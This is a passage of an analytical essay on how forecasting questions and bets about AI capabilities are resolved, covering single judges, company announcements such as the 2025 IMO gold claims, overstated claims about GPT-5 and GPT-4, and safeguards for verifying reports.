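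Surge tested for this by showing people the pictures without the prompts and asking them to guess the prompts. In the published sample, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. One person put the bell around the llama's neck and another put it on its snout. Several noticed that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand, which Surge's writer says he missed because he expected to see the astronaut holding it. The exercise is stricter than the bet, since people leave out details they have seen, but it is a useful check on a judge who knows what to look for.

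Surge then had 20 raters compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 without telling them which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, including the basketball prompt, which Alexander had counted as a success for Imagen and a failure for DALL-E 2.

Surge acknowledged that Alexander might have higher-resolution copies in which the lipstick was easier to see, so the two sides may have been judging from different copies. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

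### Two out of five, then five out of five

By then other people were forecasting Chen's opinion. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) would resolve yes only if a model won "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The resolved question shows a community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters. Alexander says prediction market users gave a 62% chance, but he doesn't name the site or date, so the two figures may come from different people at different times.

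In January 2024, Chen's team tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, with ten images per prompt and five raters. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. According to Surge AI, DALL-E 3 succeeded on nine of the ten cat pictures and two of the ten farmers, but on none of the llamas, ravens or astronauts. Chen ruled that DALL-E 3 had passed two of the five prompts, and the Metaculus question resolved no.

Some traders were furious and insulted Chen, but the ruling was strict but defensible. No picture had a bell on the llama's tail or a key in the raven's mouth, so a more lenient judge could have found the third success only among the astronaut pictures. Two of those came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but it was unclear what was on its mouth. Surge asked people who write image prompts for a living to describe both pictures,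 and they saw a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been.

Another batch of ten astronauts might still have changed the answer, since a generator that gets the astronaut right 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Forecasters could also have learned how strict Chen was from his 2022 ratings, which were public before the Metaculus question opened. In hindsight the 90% forecast looks too high, but a single miss doesn't prove that, since even well-calibrated 90% forecasts miss one time in ten.

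Later in 2024 someone on the chat service Discord claimed that Imagen had passed in September. He hadn't posted the pictures publicly and couldn't remember all the details. He thought he had used Imagen 2, but Alexander suspected from the timing that it was Imagen 3. Another set of pictures, made with Imagen 3 in December, seemed to Alexander to pass three prompts. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its original date.

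On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT's 4o model, and all five pictures were right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The bet could still be settled after Chen disappeared because its terms had named a different judge three years earlier. The Metaculus question named only Chen, so it would have had no judge if he had disappeared before January 2024.

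The choice of judge moved the date of success by well over a year. Alexander thought a model had passed in September 2022, but none had met Chen's standard by January 2024. A forecaster could have predicted the progress of image generators perfectly and still have been wrong about the date by more than a year. By June 2025 the pictures were good enough that the judge's strictness mattered much less.

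### Caplan marks his own exam

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labour economics midterm. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that an AI would soon do much better. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he will give his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029 to an AI that Barnett selects, which gets one try at each. Caplan will mark the answers as if one of his students had written them, and Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five.

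Letting Barnett choose the model is sensible, because he wants the AI to succeed and so has a reason to pick the best one. Making the marking fair is harder. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or marked unfairly, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok or another economist both bettors accept. Tabarrok may replace the exam with the next most recent one, but the terms don't let him change a mark. Caplan would presumably mark the replacement too, so an appeal protects Barnett better against a flawed exam than against harsh marking. If appeals exclude more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

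Under another clause, if death or incapacity prevents either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the $500 that Barnett paid in advance. Barnett could therefore lose because the examiner died, no matter how well the AI could do on the exams.

The first test came within three months. In Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, GPT-4 scored 73 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett ran and marked the same exam separately, and in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* he reported a score of 66, also an A because the grade starts at 60. Barnett stood to profit from a high mark but gave the lower one, so there is little sign that money swayed either of them.

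Caplan's and Barnett's marks differ by 31 points across the eight questions, but most of the differences cancel out, so their totals are closer. Part of the difference comes from the model, which gave different answers in the two runs. For instance, it got a true-or-false question about credit markets wrong for Caplan and right for Barnett. But on a question about the minimum wage it made much the same points both times, including the same mistake about demand. Caplan awarded 17 points out of 20 and Barnett awarded 8. Barnett, who isn't an economist, had tried to copy Caplan's fussy style and evidently overdid it. The B range covers only 15 points, so a nine-point disagreement over one question could easily change a grade.

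Caplan first thought that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post, which contained the exam. Friends told him that the model had no new training data, but he wanted a better test. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) gave it his latest undergraduate exam instead. He marked the answers himself and gave GPT-4 74 out of 90, another A.

Caplan did not concede after the first A, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam and the results are independent, it would fall short of five A's out of six 11% of the time, which is consistent with his estimate. A market listed in early 2025 on Manifold's page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave him a 7% chance. The deadline is still more than two years away.

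GPT-4 did much worse on another professor's exams. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that it scored four out of 90 on questions from final exams at the University of Rochester, as marked by the economist who taught the course. The exams were different too, so marking alone can't explain the gap. But a question about whether GPT-4 could pass "an undergraduate economics exam" would have resolved yes with one professor and no with the other. Barnett's bet avoided this ambiguity because he knew whose exams would be used and who would mark them.

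Caplan has even more discretion in a later bet with Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the economy or cause a catastrophe. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, it is "plausible — according to Bryan Caplan" that the world's real output in some year was at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky's side only has to be plausible, which partly makes up for letting one bettor be the judge.

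### When somebody has to find the prompt

Alexander and Caplan knew in advance what they would ask the models. Other questions are about whether anyone can find a prompt that works, so the answer depends on how well people write prompts and how long they keep trying.

In a 2023 Manifold market, traders bet on whether someone would find a prompt that let GPT-4 solve easy Sudoku puzzles. In such a contest, the person prompting the model could solve the puzzle for it, one hint at a time. To prevent this, Manifold's *Will anyone prompt a GPT model to play "Colossal Cave Adventure" well* uses a rule that it compares to the Sudoku market's. The prompt may begin with introductory material, but after that it must consist of fixed turns in which only the game's output can vary. A script should be able to run the whole exchange without a person.

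*Colossal Cave Adventure* is a 1976 text game in which the player explores a cave and brings back treasures. The common version has 15 treasures. A market on the game would resolve yes if, by the end of 2024, someone posted a prompting method in the comments that got a model to bring back five. On each turn, the method could repeat facts that a human player could look up, such as the player's inventory, but could not include hints about the current position. The model could not use outside tools. The market's creator promised not to bet.

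The creator doesn't have to be good at writing prompts under this arrangement, because traders who hold yes shares have a reason to look for a prompt that works. But in a small market the reward may not be worth the hours, and then the question resolves no for lack of interest. Another Manifold market, about the Lonpos puzzle, required a public prompt of fewer than 300 words that other people could replicate. The word limit was meant to keep people from putting the solution method in the prompt.

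A creator can also set the prompt in advance and do the testing alone. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic* used a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10, and whoever reaches 30 wins. The creator promised to play 20 games against GPT-5 with an already public prompt, choosing the opposing moves at random. The market would resolve yes if GPT-5 avoided mistakenly giving its opponent an immediate win in at least 90% of the games. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the test to check the ruling. But the test could underrate GPT-5 if a prompt written with older models in mind didn't suit the new one.

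Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* also fixed most of the prompt, but it required "good consistency" and left the creator to judge what that meant. A forecaster who knew that GPT-5 would solve 80% of the puzzles still wouldn't have known how the market would resolve.

### A resolver who had to change the method

To resolve his Manifold market *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)*, Jacob Pfau had to interpret other people's tests but did not have to run his own. The market would resolve yes if less than a year passed between the first AI to succeed on more than half of tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes and the first to do so on tasks that take one to four hours. Pfau said he would normally rely on reports from METR, OpenAI or another large AI organisation, and that he would not trade in the market.

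METR then began to report time horizons instead of success rates for bands of task lengths. In September 2025 Pfau proposed replacing each band with its geometric mean:

√(15 × 60) = 30 minutes

√(60 × 240) = 120 minutes

The market would now measure the time between the first model with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes and the first with a horizon of two hours. The conversion is well justified because METR's curve depends on the logarithm of task length and is symmetrical around the horizon. If the tasks in a band are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a model whose horizon is at the band's geometric mean will on average succeed on exactly half of them.

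Pfau took the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, as the first model and GPT-5, from August 2025, as the second, which made the gap about ten months. He announced that he would resolve the market yes unless someone objected, and asked any objectors to suggest a better method. The market resolved yes about a day later.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon was 29 minutes, just short of the new threshold. Pfau's decision to count it seems lenient, but it could not have changed the result, because starting from a later model would have made the gap even shorter. Only a starting date before August 2024 could have changed the answer to no.

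Pfau's solution was reasonable, and it was easier to trust because he had no bet on the market. But one day is a short time for objections, especially when a creator chooses a new method after the results are known. The original criteria could have specified what would happen if METR stopped reporting by task band.

### Why use a single resolver

Having one person resolve a question costs little. Alexander and Vitor had $100 at stake, so paying ten raters would have made no sense, but Surge supplied its raters and neither bettor had to hire them. One person can also resolve questions that would take Metaculus' administrators longer than their limit of about fifteen minutes. Pfau settled his market within a day or so of proposing the method.

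Forecasters can also study one person's standard. Caplan published his exam, suggested answers, grade boundaries and reasons for each mark. A forecaster can learn more about what he will accept as an A from these than from a phrase such as "expert-level economics".

One person can also use common sense when a question's wording doesn't fit what happened. Pfau did this when METR changed its reports, and Gwern did it when he allowed for the picture's yellow tint. A program that measured the colour of the basketball might have failed the picture.

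These advantages are greatest when the result is clear. Gwern's task in 2025 was easy, but in 2022 and 2024 the answer depended on how a viewer read a few small details. The criteria can therefore let one person rule on clear results and bring in more raters only when a bettor or trader objects. Most questions would then take no more work to resolve than they do now.

### Reducing the risks

The remedies below are mostly cheap if the question writer thinks of them before forecasting opens.

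| Risk | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The resolver writes poor prompts | Fix the prompt, or accept any prompt that a script can run | A fixed prompt may not suit a new model |
| The resolver can't get the best model | Let the side betting on yes choose and supply it | The developer may refuse access |
| The resolver is unusually strict or lenient | Publish rulings on sample outputs beforehand | New models may fail in unfamiliar ways |
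| The resolver gains from one answer | Ban the resolver from trading, or use blind raters | The AI's style may give it away |
| The model changes | Record its version, settings and date, and save every output | The developer may withdraw the version |
| The resolver disappears | Name a deputy and a date for the handover | The deputy may apply another standard |

Blind rating would be difficult in Caplan's bet. He could mix the AI's typed answers with students' answers and mark them without knowing who wrote which, but someone would first have to remove remarks that identify the AI and set questions that don't need a diagram. GPT-4's answer to the minimum wage question, which asked for a diagram, began by explaining that it couldn't draw one.

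A deputy also needs preparation. If Chen and a deputy had both rated the 2022 pictures, forecasters would have known how closely the two raters agreed about the llama before the deputy had to take over. The raters could also have decided in advance whether an orange basketball counted as red.

Publishing every output probably gives more protection for the money than any other remedy. Alexander's early claim of victory did little harm because he posted the pictures, so his readers could object and Surge could rate them. The claim made on Discord two years later may well have been correct, but nobody could check it because it came without the pictures or the name of the model.

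## Questions settled by announcements and press reports

Most resolvers decide whether the criteria are met by reading what a company, a prize committee or a newspaper has published, without testing the AI system themselves. In July 2025, two companies announced the same score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some questions about an AI winning gold there resolved yes and others no, because their criteria required different kinds of announcement.

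### Two scores of 35

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the Olympiad's six problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so both models scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold.

OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs and then posted the proofs online, according to Scientific American. The Olympiad's coordinators, who mark the students' work, graded the proofs from Google DeepMind's model. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. It adds that the coordinators checked only the answers, not the model or the process that produced them. Scientific American quotes Dolinar as saying that the organisation could not establish how much computing power the models used, whether people had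 helped them, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

Each company was therefore claiming that the proofs were correct and that a model had produced them under the stated conditions. Any competent mathematician can check the first claim, but the public had only the company's word for the second. A question about an open theorem could ignore the second claim, since a correct proof would settle the question. But the Olympiad's problems already had solutions, so the result was interesting only if the model had found its proofs within the time limit and without help.

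Even the marks described as official were less certain than readers might assume. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate answers on the spot. Students' marks come from a slower process that uses confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders and discussion among coordinators to keep the marking consistent. Joseph Myers had anticipated the problem in June in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a record of discussions among users of the proof-checking software Lean. He wrote that a fair comparison with students would require the same unpublished marking schemes, and he thought companies that wanted such a comparison should already have been talking to the organisers.

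Small differences in marking mattered because losing a single point would have dropped either model from gold to silver. If a strict marker had a 95% chance of giving full marks to each of the five proofs, a model would have had a 0.95⁵ = 77% chance of keeping its gold. But the proofs are public, and a commenter who read both companies' answers to three of the problems expected full marks for all of them. There is little reason to doubt the scores, though much less is known about how the models achieved them.

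### One event, several answers

The table shows how the July results affected seven questions.

| Question | What it required | Effect of the July results |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, list of olympiads | An AI wins gold | The creator ruled yes |
| Manifold, detailed rules | Reliable publications report a gold-level score within a month, under human time limits | Both announcements came in time |
| Manifold, main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | The answer depended on what either man said |
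| Christiano's second forecast | An AI solves the hardest problem | Neither model solved it |
| Manifold, public models | People outside the lab can get gold-level answers from a model available before the contest | The creator ruled no |
| Polymarket | The IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | The last trades put no at about 99.9% |
| Kalshi | An AI wins the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize | A company's score was not enough |

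The most lenient question was Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*. It covered eight olympiads, and its one line of criteria was that the AI "must win Gold" in the competition before the end of 2025. Strictly speaking, no AI could do that, because the medals go to students. A commenter posted Google DeepMind's announcement, and the creator, who was new to the site, resolved the mathematics answer to yes. Most traders surely expected the question to be read that way.

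The same criteria worked less well for other subjects. The creator believed the physics, chemistry and biology contests were pen-and-paper exams. A trader pointed out that the physics contest awards 30 points for theory and 20 for experiments, so a system that scored nothing on the experiments would have almost no chance of gold. A company could still announce a "gold-medal" performance on the theory paper alone, and a resolver who relied on the headline would probably accept it.

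Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had more careful criteria. The AI had to work within the students' time limits, without internet access, and without having seen the problems beforehand. These rules would have excluded a repeat of Google DeepMind's 2024 performance, when its systems reached silver but computed for two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language. Luong and Lockhart report that the 2025 model read the official problems and finished within the time limit.

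However, the market left it to "reliable publications" to report the result, and a newspaper usually can't tell whether a company kept to a time limit. One trader also asked whether the AI would get several chances at each problem when a student gets only one. Another replied that a system writing formal proofs could try a billion times, since a program can check them, but that nobody would read ten versions of a proof in ordinary language. The criteria themselves didn't limit the number of attempts. Google DeepMind's model explored several solutions in parallel before it answered, which the criteria appear to allow.

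### Christiano, Yudkowsky and "technical capability"

The main Manifold market grew out of a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, about how suddenly AI would improve. In February 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

Yudkowsky first gave his figure for the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI systems, then noticed that its organisers required the AI to be open source before the first day of the Olympiad. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the answer no even if the ability existed, and changed his forecast to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's version of the question was whether an AI built before the Olympiad could win gold there.

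Yudkowsky's and Christiano's versions differ on an AI built after the Olympiad. If a company had trained a model in October 2025 without any material from that year's contest, and the model had then solved five of the problems, it would have counted under Yudkowsky's wording but not under Christiano's.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, traders began to argue about whether a model could qualify by solving problems from a contest held before it existed. One wanted to test OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 problems and count a gold-level score, provided OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen them. Another objected that o3-mini didn't exist when the 2024 contest took place. Christiano settled the dispute by commenting that he would judge by the 2025 Olympiad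 alone and only count a system built before it. He expected Yudkowsky to agree. His ruling came months before the contest, so traders could adjust their bets before anyone knew the result.

The rule had a weakness unrelated to dates. Both men had a reputation at stake and either could settle the market, so the one who had given the event a higher probability could declare that it had happened. An admission by Christiano would have been more convincing, because it would have counted against his own forecast. A market that required the loser to concede would be harder to resolve wrongly, but a stubborn loser could delay it.

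Their scores also depended on the ruling. Under logarithmic scoring, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome, a yes would put Yudkowsky ahead by log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit. A no would put Christiano ahead by log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits. The gap is larger after a yes because Yudkowsky's probability for gold was twice Christiano's, while their probabilities against it were close.

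Even a market's status can be misreported. The main market's page carries the line "resolved Dec 9", apparently because Manifold had cancelled a parallel version of the market that used sweepstakes money. The line was already on the page in April 2025, three months before the contest, with the result given as "N/A" and no trading volume. Anyone who collected market results automatically could easily mistake it for a ruling on the Olympiad made at the end of 2025.

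Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four Olympiads. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In either case, problem 3 would count instead. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and neither company's model solved it.

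The exception mattered in 2024, when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Christiano's procedure therefore selected problem 3, which Google DeepMind's systems failed to solve. They did solve problem 6, which only five students solved. A newspaper could accurately have reported that an AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2024 Olympiad, but under the forecast's definition, it had not. Christiano had acknowledged that it would be better to choose the hardest problem after seeing the test, but he wanted a procedure that left no room for discretion.

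### When a gold medal means a prize

The titles of Polymarket's and Kalshi's markets were about a gold medal, but the rules relied on two prizes for open AI systems, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The trading firm XTX Markets created the AIMO Prize in 2023 as a $10 million fund. Its $5 million grand prize is for a publicly shared model that performs at gold-medal level.

The fund is meant to encourage open development, so it makes sense for XTX Markets to withhold the money from a company that keeps its model private. But this condition makes the prize a poor measure of what the best AI systems can do, because companies tend not to make those public. Neither of the models that scored 35 in July was public at the time.

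Kalshi described its question in three different ways. The headline is *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* Under the summary below it, the market resolves yes if an AI "has won the gold medal", with the outcome verified from the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets. The contract itself, Kalshi's *IMOAI*, pays only if someone has won the Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize by the deadline, and its payout criterion doesn't mention a medal. A trader who read only the headline and summary could reasonably have bought yes shares after the July announcements and been wrong about what the contract covered.

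Under Polymarket's rules, the market resolves yes if "any AI gets a gold medal". The rules then name the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the resolution source, with a yes if either shows that an AI has won. A prize is therefore sufficient for a yes, but the rules don't explicitly require one. Traders evidently concluded that a prize was necessary. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, a record of the trades, shows about $1 million in volume and final trades at around 99.9 cents for no, even though many newspapers would have said that an AI had already won a gold medal.

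An earlier Polymarket question avoided the confusion by naming the prize in its title, which made clear that it was not about the best private model. According to Struct's *Will an AI win the $5 million AI Math Olympiad Prize*, the question would resolve yes if the AIMO Prize, XTX Markets or the Olympiad announced an award by the end of July 2024.

Before the 2025 contest, a trader on Manifold's detailed market noticed that the real-money markets were at about 30% and Manifold at about 70%. Another trader suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If so, the two groups of traders need not have disagreed about the technology, although a reader who compared only the markets' titles would have thought that one group was far more sceptical about AI. Suppose a trader gave a gold-level score a 70% chance (*t* in the formula for a faulty question) and thought that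 such a score would lead to a prize in time 43% of the time (*h*). That trader should have paid 30 cents for a yes on the prize (0.7 × 0.43 = 0.3).

### What people outside the companies could do

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) also excluded private models, but its access requirement was much easier to meet. A few outside testers were enough if the public knew about the model and there was credible evidence that people unconnected with the developer had run it and obtained the solutions. The creator wanted to keep information about the problems from reaching the AI, and a model that outsiders had before the contest was less likely to have been trained on the answers.

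He resolved the market as "no" on 29 July. His main evidence came from MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, which had found that no available model came close to gold. A trader pointed to a paper in which researchers reported solving the first five problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, and suggested giving people time to try clever prompts. The creator rejected the paper because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled many solutions.

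The hints were short. The researchers suggested induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2, according to a commenter on the coordinator's post. But choosing the right method requires knowing a good deal about a problem, and by then anyone could look up the solutions. Google DeepMind had also given its model hints, but those were general advice on approaching Olympiad problems. On Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which stood at 6%, traders also argued about whether to count a public model if the software around it appeared only after the contest.

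The creator of the resolved market offered to admit his error and pay yes bettors twice what they would have won if somebody found a prompting method that met two conditions. The method had to win gold on the 2025 problems with one of the existing models, and exactly the same method then had to win gold or nearly so on the 2026 problems. Nobody could have tailored the method to problems that didn't exist yet, so success in 2026 would show that the public model had been capable of winning gold all along.

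His ruling was fair, but it came only nine days after the contest ended. A better attempt can always show that a "no" based on existing evidence was wrong, and the question gave no date by which one had to appear. With a deadline of, say, two months, traders would have known how long they had to look.

### Perfect scores and a falling price in 2026

Polymarket used the same rules for 2026. In June, traders were paying 82 cents for a yes on Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. The Olympiad took place in July, and reports of perfect AI scores followed. By August, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed a chance between 15% and 22%.

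The price fell even as the evidence for the ability became stronger. If the reported scores are right, *t* is 1, and the price is an estimate of how likely the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize is to recognise a winner by the deadline of 31 December. Some traders in June may have read only the title and learned the rules later. But the market was small, with about $10,000 in total volume by August, so a few people could have moved the price a lot.

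Copying the old wording was a mistake. The new market opened four months after the July 2025 results had shown that an AI could reach a gold-level score without either prize being awarded. Polymarket could have asked separately whether an AI would reach a gold-level score and whether anyone would win either prize, or at least changed the title.

### What the medal measured

Even a well-chosen question could resolve yes and give a misleading picture of progress. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the problems happened to reveal very little about what the new models could do. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which run from about 5 for an easy problem to 50 for a "brutal" one. The Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the five problems the models solved were rated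 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they didn't solve was rated 50.

Google had already reported in May that an earlier version of its model could solve a problem rated 30 from an American contest. In 2024 its specialised systems had solved one rated 40 at the Olympiad. The five solved problems were easier than both of these, so solving them didn't require a new level of ability. The sixth was so hard that failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

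The choice of problems may well have decided the medal. A model that always solves easy and medium problems and never solves hard ones would solve four in a typical year. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, four full solutions had been enough for gold in only three of the previous ten years, and the rest had required five. In 2025 the same model would have solved five and won gold. The threshold also depends on how well that year's students do, because gold goes to about the top 8% of them. The answer to a question about gold therefore depends partly on the problems and the students, as well as on the model's ability.

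Epoch AI still saw a real improvement in reliability. The companies' models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the models already available. MathArena gave it four attempts per problem, and for each attempt the model compared 32 of its own solutions and picked the best. Even then, it fully solved only the problem rated 25, with substantial partial credit on the two rated 15. Improving from that to five correct submissions would be valuable to anyone who needs dependable proofs, even if the mathematics was no harder.

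That argument is persuasive about the 2025 problems, but it doesn't make the yes rulings wrong, because the traders had bet on a gold-level score and the models achieved one. To forecast mathematical ability, it would have been better to ask about problems above a stated difficulty or about the average result over several contests.

### Reports that were wrong

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of these problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom called the claim a dramatic misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post.

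GPT-5's literature search was useful, since some of these papers were obscure and Bloom had missed them. But the post presented it as a success at research. A forecasting question about whether an AI would solve an open Erdős problem could have resolved wrongly because of the post if its criteria accepted an announcement from the developer. The criteria also needed to define "open", because a website can list a problem as open long after someone has solved it.

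OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 and the American bar exam took longer to unravel. In March 2023 the company announced that the model had passed a simulated exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) and found that the comparison relied on people who sat the exam in February. Many of them had failed it the previous July, and they score worse than test takers in general. The same GPT-4 score looks much less impressive against other groups:

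| Comparison group | Estimated percentile overall | Estimated percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

A question about whether an AI would pass the bar exam would have been largely unaffected, because the reported score was above the pass mark. A question about whether an AI would score in the top 10% would have resolved yes based on OpenAI's announcement, but no if GPT-4 were compared with any of these groups. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice section but criticised how OpenAI's collaborators had graded the essays. OpenAI had run a real test, and the error was largely in the comparison, which few journalists could have checked on the day.

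### Abilities that nobody has reported

A question that requires an announcement to resolve yes can also wrongly resolve no, because companies choose when to describe models the public hasn't seen. A trader on the main Manifold market expected that a company might keep a gold-level model secret for longer if it thought the model was close to a very powerful general AI. In that case, public reports of the most important advances would take the longest to appear.

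Even a company willing to disclose its results may have to wait for a suitable test. The Olympiad takes place once a year, so a model that reached gold-medal ability in August 2024 could not have demonstrated it on new Olympiad problems until the following July. A question that counts only contest results can therefore resolve almost a year after a model gains the ability, plus any delay in grading or publication.

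A constant reporting delay has a large effect on a question with a short deadline. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a company will develop some ability within 24 months and considers every month equally likely. The chance that the ability exists after 12 months is 50%. If the company always takes six months to report it, the chance of a public report by then is 25%, because the ability would have to arrive in the first six months.

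Unreported failures also distort the record. The coordinator points out in the post that students who score zero on a problem still have their marks published, while no formal agreement covered the AI companies. A company whose model had done badly could have said nothing, like the team in Tao's analogy that silently withdraws.

A question can reduce wrong "no" answers by setting one deadline for the ability and a later one for the evidence. For example, it could ask whether a model that existed by 31 December was able to reach gold, and accept evidence published up to the following June. In the example above, the extra six months would bring the forecast back to 50%. The resolver would then need evidence of when the company finished the model, such as a dated record of its files held by an outside auditor. The company's own recollection would be weak evidence if the company stood to gain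 from being first.

### Checking a report before accepting it

Three safeguards can help a resolver who relies on reports: waiting for objections, naming somebody to verify the claim, and requiring outsiders to repeat the result. They would have had different effects on the three claims about GPT-5, GPT-4 and the 2025 Olympiad.

| Rule | Ten Erdős problems solved | Top 10% on the bar exam | Gold-level score in 2025 |
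|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the developer's word | Wrong yes | Wrong yes | Yes |
| Wait 30 days for a serious objection | No | Wrong yes | Yes, if the question is only about the proofs |
| Ask a named expert | No, if the expert is Bloom | No, if the expert checks the comparison group | Yes for Google DeepMind's proofs |
| Require outsiders to repeat the result | No | No, if they also check the comparison | No, because the models were private |

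A waiting period costs almost nothing and works well when many people can inspect the evidence. Suppose that 80% of announcements are right, that critics never overturn a correct one, and that they expose half of the remaining false ones each month. After three months only an eighth of the false announcements would still stand, and the probability that a surviving one is right would be

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.125) = 97%

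The calculation depends on somebody looking for mistakes. A famous claim about Erdős problems drew an expert's attention at once, but an obscure false claim might go uncorrected for years because nobody checks it. If the company withholds the outputs, waiting may reveal nothing.

A named verifier solves that problem only if the verifier agrees to do the work and has access to the relevant evidence. The Olympiad's coordinators could verify proofs but not computing budgets. XTX Markets can verify that it has awarded its prize, but a forecaster learns little from that about private models. The criteria should therefore specify what the verifier has to confirm. For a mathematics question, that might be that the proof is correct, that no earlier solution exists and how much humans helped.

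Requiring outsiders to repeat the result is the strongest of the three for a skill, because it tests whether the model still performs well when other people use it. It is too strict for a feat, where one correct proof is enough. It also makes a question about what AI can do depend on what companies release, as it would have for the July 2025 models. A company could avoid this problem by letting independent testers run a private model under agreed conditions, on problems the testers supply.

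In 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving a problem about these equations, but it requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Under those rules, no claim made in 2026 could qualify before 2028, even with a flawless proof. A forecasting question about the same problem could resolve yes on the day of a developer's announcement if it accepted the developer's word.

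A two-year wait ties up traders' money for a long time, but a formal proof can shorten it. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language, so reviewers don't have to search a long argument for gaps. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem, because a small change in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. A question writer could accept either the institute's full procedure or a formal proof whose statement two named specialists have approved, and could rule out annulling the question while the specialists are still reviewing the statement.

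## Panels of judges and written test procedures

A panel's ruling depends less on how strict any one judge is. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of ruling correctly on a borderline case. If the judges err independently, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But judges may all misread a vague sentence in the same way. A written test procedure reduces this problem by specifying what to run and what to count.

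### Experts who rule on tests nobody ran

Alongside its dictionary, Parallel launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who would rule on questions for any forecasting project. One of its purposes was to settle questions about capabilities that nobody had tried to demonstrate. Parallel gave the example of a hypothetical prediction, made in 2000, that by 2020 a program could play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, would very plausibly have worked for Othello, but nobody had built that version, so the prediction was wrong if read strictly.

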